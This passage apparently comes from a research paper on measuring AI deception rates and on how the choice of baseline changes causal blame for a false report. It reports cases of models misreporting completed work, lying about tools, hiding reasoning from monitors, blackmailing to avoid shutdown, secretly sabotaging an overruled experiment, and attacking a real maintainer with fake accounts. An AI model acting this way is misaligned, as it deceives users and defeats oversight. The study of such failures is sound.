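Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Before GPT-5.4 was released, they registered forecasts of its rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They later improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, but did not look at the real rates until they had finalized the revised forecasts. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

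Across the three releases, the forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method separates common misbehavior from rare misbehavior, but the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were ten times too low. The size of the errors is more informative. The median error was a factor of 1.5, in either direction, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

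The simulation method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. For 13 of these changes, the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation method got 12 right and the usual test got 7. All 13 concerned disallowed content, such as hate or violence, so the comparison is not direct evidence about deception.

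The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the predecessor's rate was for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, and the registered statistical test showed no overall advantage for the simulation. Among the categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer for 8 of 11. The table gives the rates per 100,000 turns for the categories that involve false or misleading claims.

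| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
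| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In five of the seven rows, GPT-5.2's rate predicted better than the simulation did. But the rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

When the false belief needs both the report and the user's failure to check, the choice between these columns hardly matters. Every rate is below 1%, so the report's strength on Beckers and Vennekens's measure is always above 0.99. The choice can matter when two systems make the same false statement and either one alone would have produced the belief. Suppose the second system lies about tools in 100 of every 100,000 turns. On $\kappa$, the system that lies more often is the greater cause. That is the second system if GPT-5.4's default rate comes from GPT-5.2's logs, but GPT-5.4 if the rate comes from its own logs.

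A forecast is also hard to check if the method keeps changing. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI says it had changed its simulation too much to fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI now forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own past conversations, the median error was again a factor of 1.5, which is larger than either predicted change. Comparing two models under the same simulation should cancel some of that error, but a 10% difference is still weak evidence.

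### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The answer may be correct, but the user could be misled about where it came from. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, which was the largest error for that model.

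An error like this can arise because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used their runs of GPT-5.4 on both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ replies to model $Y$'s users, and $r(X)$ its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

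The left side compares the forecast with reality. The first ratio on the right uses the same model and simulation but changes the source of the conversations. The last ratio uses the same conversation source and compares the simulation with the live product. The two ratios can partly or fully cancel. For example, if new conversations make the forecast twice as high as it should be and the simulation makes it half as high, the forecast will look perfect.

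Switching the conversations changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, so a perfect simulation would have left an error no larger than that. For calculator hacking, the simulation must account for a factor of at least $21/2.5$, or about 8. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

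Raising $p$ by a factor of 2.5, from 0.002 to 0.005, barely changes the verdict on our false report. The report's strength on Beckers and Vennekens's measure falls from 0.998 to 0.995.

The simulation's much larger error raises a different problem. The same weights, given similar conversations, misbehaved at very different rates depending on the software around them. If the reference class is "this model in real use", a simulation can represent it badly even when it uses only real conversations.

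Calculator hacking also shows how quickly a habit can become or stop being normal. In GPT-5.1 it was the most common of the misaligned behaviors OpenAI tracked across these releases. Its rate fell to 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 and rose again in GPT-5.4. OpenAI found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but given the earlier miss, the true rate may not be zero. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found the habit before GPT-5.1's release, even though the model that originally answered those conversations did not have it.

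### Public conversations in place of private logs

The developer, which may be partly to blame for a false report, can inspect its private logs, but a user who wants to argue that the report was abnormal can't. Under the probabilistic measures, the developer could even benefit from a record of frequent false reports, since a higher $p$ shifts causal responsibility from the assistant to a user who did not check.

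Outsiders can try to estimate the rates from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. In the test by Williams and colleagues, these estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

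*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin, but the real rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking about as often in the public conversations as in real use. Because those conversations predate the behavior, it must have come from the model rather than from anything unusual about its later users.

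The results were far worse for the categories that matter most here, the six that Sheahan and Carroll marked as most relevant to agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). These include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors may account for much of this, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, six of them agentic, was only a factor of 3.6. Still, the conversations' poor results aren't surprising, since about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

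Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can check a claimed tool result against the record of tool calls, but it may need the chain of thought to tell that a confident answer hides a doubt. WildChat may therefore be good enough to show that an ordinary kind of misbehavior is rare and to compare models, including those from different companies, but it can't replace the logs of a coding assistant.

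### Whose conversations the logs leave out

Even the private sample covers only part of what OpenAI's models do. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products.

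If our coding assistant ran on GPT-5.4 through Codex or the API, none of its jobs would be in the sample behind the rate of 206.8 per 100,000. That rate describes the same model used as a chatbot by different users, so using it as the default would mean judging a coding agent against a chatbot's behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate figures for OpenAI employees' use of Codex. They come from a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, each with at least one tool call. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while a language model imitated the tools. A monitor then graded each turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

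| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

Overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success usually fall into the lower band. The rates in that band are far higher than any in the ChatGPT sample, but they cover 11 categories, and deception is only one of them. Astra's share of final turns with a false report must therefore be below 13.62%, though we can't tell how far below. The upper band contains more serious acts, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Both models worked from the same starting points, so the difference between them doesn't come from different tasks. Astra did have a higher rate in one category, searching for credentials.

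Using these rates as a default is a problem because the count already depends on what people expect. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". If agents bypassed safeguards so often that users came to expect it, the same act might no longer qualify, and the measured rate could fall while the behavior became more common.

Comparisons over time are risky for a similar reason. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in September was 0.135%, about 13 times as high. OpenAI did find that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the same situations, but some of the increase may come from new definitions, since OpenAI had also redefined the levels and increased the number of categories from 6 to 11.

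One internal case closely resembles our false test report. According to the monitor's summary in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer. If the summary is right about what Sol knew, the case seems to meet the belief condition for deception. We can't tell from the summary whether anyone relied on the draft before the challenge.

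### Rare acts and mistaken graders

Some acts are too rare to show up in a sample. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a model does something once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples, so a count of zero is compatible with a small positive rate. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count before computing their ratios to avoid dividing by zero.

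This limit matters little in our original case, because the report's causal strength is almost exactly 1 whether $p$ is zero or 1 in 200,000. But when either of two false statements would have been enough on its own, we might be unable to tell from the sample which source has the higher $\kappa$.

Grading errors can distort even a large sample. Let $t$ be the share of real cases that the grader catches and $f$ the share of innocent turns that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

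$$p_{\text{measured}} = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose an act occurs in 200 of every 100,000 turns, and the grader catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other turns. It will flag about 280 turns per 100,000, and more than a third of those flags will be mistakes. When an act is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can change the default considerably.

Fabricated facts had the highest rate of any dishonesty category in the GPT-5.4 sample, but that rate may be one of the least reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card warns that the grader for this category has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are wrong. The GPT-5.5 card suggests that some false alarms may come from the software that removes personal details from conversations before grading.

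Graders also miss cases. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real internal transcripts that people had labeled severity 3, running it ten times on each. The monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of the runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure fell to 69%. When OpenAI removed the relevant category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, it gave fewer than half of the known severity-3 cases a rating of 3, though it still rated 95% of them at least 2. A new form of deception could therefore look rarer than it is because nobody has described it to the monitor.

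### Deception that leaves no trace

Successful deception is hard to count because it goes undetected. Graders for dishonesty often rely on the model's chain of thought to show that it knows a claim is false. If the model stops writing this down, the recorded rate of deception will fall even if its behavior stays the same.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes do so. These findings are a reason for caution about the drop from 73 serious flags to 34, because the monitor judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought.

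Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. Another OpenAI test gives the model a task that needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model admits this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. Because the test checks what the model tells the user, a less revealing chain of thought can't explain the result. Awareness of being tested could still contribute to the improvement. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

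Undetected deception can also reverse a judgment about which of two causes is greater. Suppose an assistant makes false reports in 40% of its jobs, the monitor catches a quarter of them and raises no false alarms, and 30% of users fail to check. The rate of false reports in the logs is then $p = 0.1$, which makes the false report a greater cause than the user's failure to check. The true rate, $p = 0.4$, would make the user's failure the greater cause. Because most of its false reports stay hidden, the assistant would receive a larger share of causal responsibility for the ones that were detected.

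## What is abnormal if the default comes from comparable models?

If an assistant makes false reports on 40% of its jobs and competing assistants make them on only 5% of similar jobs, another false report is fairly ordinary compared with the assistant's own record. It is still unusual by a population-level norm, meaning what agents of its kind usually do. Under this default, an assistant can't make its misconduct normal just by repeating it, but someone has to decide which other models are of its kind.

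### Which models belong in the group

The comparison group could contain models from the same developer or generation, or models with similar capabilities, tools or intended uses. Several of these features affect behavior. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 38 models under social pressure, such as a user insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. How a model refused or gave in depended partly on its developer.

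The software around a model matters too. In another of Parikh's tests, a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents.

Parikh also looked for behavior very close to our false report. For each of 14 combinations of model and software, he counted the runs, out of 18, in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. By that standard our assistant's report is abnormal, although 18 runs are too few to reliably detect a behavior that appears once in a hundred jobs.

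A larger test shows how much the default depends on which models are in the group. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put pressure on the model, such as a message from an authority or a broken tool, but the model could still report honestly. A grader compared what the model told the user with what it had done. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

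Suppose an assistant running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a rate of 16.5%, misleads a user on one of these tasks. The table gives the average rate among the other models for four ways of choosing the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Other models | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 1 | 24.8% |
| Released in the same month | 4 | 6.1% |
| Also sold as a "Flash" model | 3 | 7.5% |
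| All models tested | 8 | 9.6% |

If 15% of users don't check such reports, the user's failure to check is the greater cause of the false belief under the first definition, and the report is the greater cause under the other three.

The rates are also uncertain. The grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was one of the models being compared, and it reached no verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 tasks. Astra's rate was 1.7% on the other 405, but it would be 16.6% across all 477 if every undecided report were misleading.

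### Fifteen models, the same conversations

Companies don't see each other's logs, so comparing models from different developers requires a shared set of prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts from WildChat, only a rough proxy for current use, to 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking then labeled each reply as containing something misaligned or not, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden.

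Eleven models appear in both the resulting ranking and one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented, often high-stakes conversations. The two rankings agree on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, and their rank correlation is 0.973, where 1 means identical orders. Moving a single model two places would produce about the same difference.

The agreement is surprising because most of the WildChat conversations are short and many are mundane. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as hallucination and poor judgment about when to refuse, in which case we can learn little about serious misconduct from the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the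 judge barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

A ranking can show that an assistant behaves worse than most of its peers, which is one ordinary meaning of "abnormal". But it doesn't include the rates, so it can't supply the probability $p$ used in the causal measures. This judge also counted every kind of misalignment, so a model's rank doesn't show how often it deceives.

### How often models misreport their work

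Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a behavior closer to inventing a test run. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, without pressuring them or suggesting that they hide anything, and checked the tool-call records to see which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the model explicitly and falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

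So in the same 1,140 runs, a false claim of a complete review is typical among incomplete reviews (52.8%) but not among all reviews (35.9%). Under the witness rule with its cutoff at one half, the claim could count as a cause of a user's false belief only if we use all reviews as the reference class.

The test requires no evidence of intent, so some of these claims may be careless rather than deceptive. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general.

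*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to meeting the belief condition for deception. It gave seven models, each from a different developer, software tasks with impossible or conflicting requirements. A response counted as deceptive if the model recognized the problem in its written reasoning but still told the user that the goal was achievable. The average deception rate was 49.9% without added incentives or pressure.

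That average is just below one half, so the deception is atypical under the witness rule. But no model was close to the average, since four had rates above 60% and three had rates below 36%. If we instead ask what most of the models do most of the time, the deception is typical. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 3.3%, would raise the average to 57.6% and make the deception typical under the witness rule too.

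Models that look honest on one test can look much less honest on another. The table compares two models that appear in three of the studies. *DecepEval* runs each task in a neutral version and an "induced" version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: app tasks under pressure | 0% | 15.0% |
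| Smyth and colleagues: false claims of a complete review, all runs | 36% | 34% |
| *DecepEval*: coding, neutral | 20.4% | 1.6% |
| *DecepEval*: coding, induced | 64.4% | 31.7% |
| *DecepEval*: long tasks, neutral | 58.3% | 1.5% |

Sol seems much less honest than Opus in the first row and much more honest in the last. The tests use different tasks, graders and definitions of deception, so these results don't necessarily conflict. But neither model has a single rate that we could use in every comparison group.

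### Tests built to provoke misconduct

In DecepEval's long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of the neutral versions and 99.6% of the induced ones. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 54.7% and 97.1%, so Grok deceived far less often than Haiku without an inducement and slightly more often with one. If the coding assistant misled its user on a routine job, the induced rates are the wrong default because they come from situations the assistant was not in. Even the neutral versions are a poor sample of ordinary work, since DecepEval chose its tasks to study deception.

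In a well-known test of this kind, Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chats without tools. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Training it on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate to about 3%.

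According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, with none of them blackmailing anyone in these scenarios. If we used those models as the comparison group, the normal rate of blackmail would be zero, and any instance would be abnormal.

But a perfect score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested. Anthropic says in the model's system card, in a passage Willison quotes, that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations of this kind.

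*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment and the project lead overrules it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone well. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and the other ten models never did in 200 combined runs.

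Secret sabotage was therefore normal for Gemini in this scenario (55% of runs) but very unusual for the other models (1 in 220 runs), so the agent-level and population-level norms disagree sharply. But Lynch and colleagues caution that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. A 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of 10%. They also refined the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have led to more sabotage by other models.

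Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to tell whether the suspicion affected the rate of sabotage.

### A dozen related models

Comparison groups of this kind usually have around a dozen members. If we treat the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested as a random sample from some wider population, their average rate of 10.4% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. That assumes that the models are independent, but they learn from overlapping text and developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. If the rates of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models tell us only as much about the population average as

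$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 12$ and a purely illustrative $\rho$ of 0.5, this is about 1.8.

Models agree more than one might expect on some things. When Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, and when he asked for a tree, 94% of their answers were oak. They don't seem to be as similar in honesty. The nine models' rates of misleading reports ranged from 0% to nearly 25%, despite whatever data they share.

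Dependence between models may not matter for a default either. If every model has copied the same bad habit, the habit is still what models usually do. Dependence does matter when we want to predict what another model would do. It also matters when an assistant and an AI reviewer both falsely tell a user that tests ran. The causal measures assumed that their falsehoods were independent, but two related models may tend to make the same false statement. Yang and colleagues point out that errors in one agent's report can also carry over into another agent's work.

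We also have to decide how much each model should count. Write $p_m$ for the rate of model $m$ and $w_m$ for its weight:

$$p = \sum_m w_m\,p_m, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

The 10.4% average gives all nine models equal weight, so it describes what a typical model does. An average weighted by use would describe what users usually encounter. It would be 3.7% if GPT-6 Astra handled 80% of all such tasks and the other eight models 2.5% each, and 21.6% if Gemini 3.1 Pro had the 80% share instead.

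If every model counts equally, a developer can gain influence over the default by releasing more models. Three of the 12 models in Smyth and colleagues' study are versions of GPT-5.6 and three are Claude 5 models, so two developers account for half the group. Weighting models by use avoids this problem, but then the most popular assistant is judged largely against its own behavior.

### A group that changes within months

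OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its system card for Astra reports adversarial tests in simulated workplaces where a model could cause unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaks of private data. Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. By default, users get a policy that tells the model when to ask them for approval. With that policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The improvement is therefore more than fivefold if we compare the models alone, but less than threefold if we compare them as OpenAI deploys them.

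Deception fell as well. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol's rate of misleading final reports was four times Astra's at the highest reasoning effort. The evaluation company Apollo Research gave the models a research task in which they could falsify data labels. Sol falsified them in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo doesn't regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra's output so often included the claim that it was being evaluated.

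A newer model can behave worse than an older one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol overstepped its instructions in coding more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A third model that falsifies labels in 20% of runs and never changes looks fairly honest next to Sol in July and very dishonest next to Astra in September. Suppose that a false label misleads a researcher who fails to check it, and that 10% of researchers fail to check. The failure to check is the greater cause if the default comes from Sol ($p = 0.36$), but the false label is the greater cause if the default comes from Astra ($p = 0.0017$).

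One could fix the group at the date of the act so that later releases can't change the verdict. This also seems fairer to the researcher, who could only have known how models behaved at the time. But this only works if someone measured the models then. As Parikh notes, providers change models and their settings without notice, so running an old model today may not show how it behaved when it misled someone.

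### Human professionals

A coding assistant does work that a human programmer might otherwise do, so programmers are another possible comparison group. DecepEval sets its tasks in 28 professional fields, including clinical medicine and aviation safety, and bases its standard for an honest response on each field's procedures, such as pausing the work or referring a problem for review. These procedures are prescriptive, and professionals may not always follow them. To find out what programmers usually do, researchers would have to give them the same jobs as the assistant and compare each programmer's reports with that programmer's command logs.

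Such a study would show whether replacing programmers with the assistant had made false reports more common at a company. It could also help explain why users don't check the reports, since they may expect an assistant to be about as honest as a colleague. But it wouldn't show what is unusual for an AI model. Suppose programmers make false reports on 1% of jobs, comparable models on 30% and our assistant on 10%. The assistant is then much less honest than programmers but much more honest than comparable models. If 20% of users fail to check, the assistant's false report is the greater cause under the human default, but the user's failure to check is the greater cause under the AI default.

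The human default would not change every time a developer releases a model, but it would be harder to measure. Parikh's tests of single replies and conversations cost a few cents per model, while programmers expect to be paid, get tired and may report more carefully when they know that researchers will read their logs. They can also lose their jobs for lying, so a lower rate of false reports among them might reflect the threat of punishment rather than greater honesty. The rate may also differ greatly between a junior contractor facing a deadline and a senior engineer reviewing payment software, and an assistant might do both jobs on the same day.

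## How does the verdict on one deceptive act change with the default?

We can test how much the default matters by holding one act fixed and changing only the rate we compare it with. The act is again the coding assistant's false report, and we assume that 30% of users fail to check such reports, so $a = 0.3$. The rates of false reports in this example are invented. A base model continuing records of coding jobs writes a false report 20% of the time. False reports make up 1 in 1,000 of the reports in the fine-tuning data and 1 in 10,000 of those in the assistant's deployment logs. Comparable models write them 80% of the time in a test that puts them under heavy pressure to finish.

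The table shows the three measures applied to each default. In each pair of scores, the first is for the report and the second is for the user's failure to check.

| Default | $p$ | Witness rule | Beckers and Vennekens | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 0.20 | both, unranked | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.001 | both, unranked | 0.999, 0.70 | 0.999, 0.70 |
| Deployment logs | 0.0001 | both, unranked | 1.00, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.70 |
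| Comparable models under pressure | 0.80 | user only | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.44, 0.94 |

Both probabilistic measures rank the report as the greater cause under the first three defaults. Under the fourth, they rank the user's failure to check higher, and the report no longer counts as a cause under the witness rule.

The second and third rows are almost identical, although one rate is ten times the other, because the gap between the two causes is $a - p$, which depends on the difference between rates and not on their ratio. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 widens the gap by only 0.0009, while going from 0.20 to 0.80, a fourfold increase, changes it by 0.6. Whether the assistant makes false reports once in 1,000 jobs or once in 10,000 greatly affects how many people are misled, but it has almost no effect on who caused this user's false belief.

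The verdict reverses only when a default makes the deceptive act common. On the probabilistic measures, that means more common than the user's failure to check, so the threshold here is 0.3. Under the witness rule, the threshold is one half. At $p = 0.4$, the user's failure is therefore the greater cause on both probabilistic measures, but under the witness rule both acts still count as causes and can't be ranked.

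If only 1 user in 2,000 failed to check, the threshold would fall to 0.0005. The report would then be the greater cause under the deployment logs and the lesser cause under the fine-tuning data. So differences between low rates can change the verdict, but only if the other cause is about equally rare.

The pretraining verdict is the least secure of the four. A slightly different prompt might reverse it by raising the base model's rate from 0.20 to 0.35. To reverse the verdict based on the logs, the logged rate would have to be wrong by a factor of 3,000.

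### Other models or other situations?

The last row of the table differs from the logs in two ways, because it covers other models and covers them under pressure. Suppose we keep the other models but count their false reports in ordinary use, at an invented rate of 0.001. The scores are then the same as for the fine-tuning data, and the report is again the greater cause. The table therefore doesn't show that the assistant looks bad by its own standards but ordinary by those of its peers.

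We can also make the opposite change and run the assistant itself through the high-pressure test. If it makes false reports 80% of the time there, the user's failure becomes the greater cause when we judge the assistant against its own record. In this example, the verdict changed entirely because of the situations ($D$), not the choice of models ($M$).

This result depends on the invented rates. If the assistant made false reports in only 5% of the high-pressure tests, the choice between its record and its peers' would matter too, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario. But anyone who calls an act normal "for models of this kind" should first check that the models were doing the same kind of job.

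### When a second false statement would have been enough

In the next case, the AI reviewer from earlier also falsely tells the user that the tests ran. Either statement alone would have misled the user. The reviewer's normal rate of such statements is set to $b = 0.3$, the same value used for the user's failure to check. Beckers and Vennekens's measure gives both sources the same score, so the table shows that score once.

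| Default for the assistant | Witness rule | Beckers and Vennekens | $\kappa$: assistant, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | both, tied | 0.56 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning data | both, tied | 0.70 | 0.001, 0.30 |
| Deployment logs | both, tied | 0.70 | 0.0001, 0.30 |
| Comparable models under pressure | neither | 0.14 | 0.80, 0.30 |

The order of the two sources on $\kappa$ reverses. The assistant is now the lesser cause under the first three defaults, where it was the greater one before, and the greater cause under the high-pressure default. The sources stay tied on the other two measures, though under the high-pressure default either both scores fall or neither source counts as a cause.

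Small differences between rare rates can also determine which cause ranks higher, as they did for GPT-5.4's lies about tools. With $b = 0.0005$, the greater cause on $\kappa$ is the assistant if the default comes from the fine-tuning data, but the reviewer if it comes from the logs.

### The July 2026 incident

Some measured rates come from a real case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe result. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it.

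An outside developer warned about the malicious content. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

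Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this looks more like attempted deception than deception. The model presented the code as safe while working to disguise what the code did, so it evidently did not believe its own claim. But the maintainer never accepted the code, so the model did not cause the decision it sought. The causal measures have the same problem whichever default we choose, because nothing can cause an approval that never happened.

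One bad outcome did happen, which is that someone outside the test became a target. It required the model to attack a project outside its task ($C$), and it required the evaluators to have connected the model to the real internet ($N$):

$$E = \min(C, N)$$

This case has the same structure as the false test report, with the evaluators in the user's place. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes that summer's incidents, including this one, to both poor operational security and problems with the models' alignment.

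Other conditions also contributed. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Configuration errors had left some tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches, according to Cyber Daily. Each condition could have its own variable, but internet access is the simplest to handle because no attack could have reached the maintainer without it.

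### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator produced the results of its actions.

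In some replays, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. With the full 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. After about four additions on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attack rate did not fall as these answers improved. The attack was therefore wrong by Mythos 5's own stated standard, even though the model nearly always attacked from that point on. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behavior, though for some the gap nearly vanished when the researchers asked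 only whether the maintainer was real.

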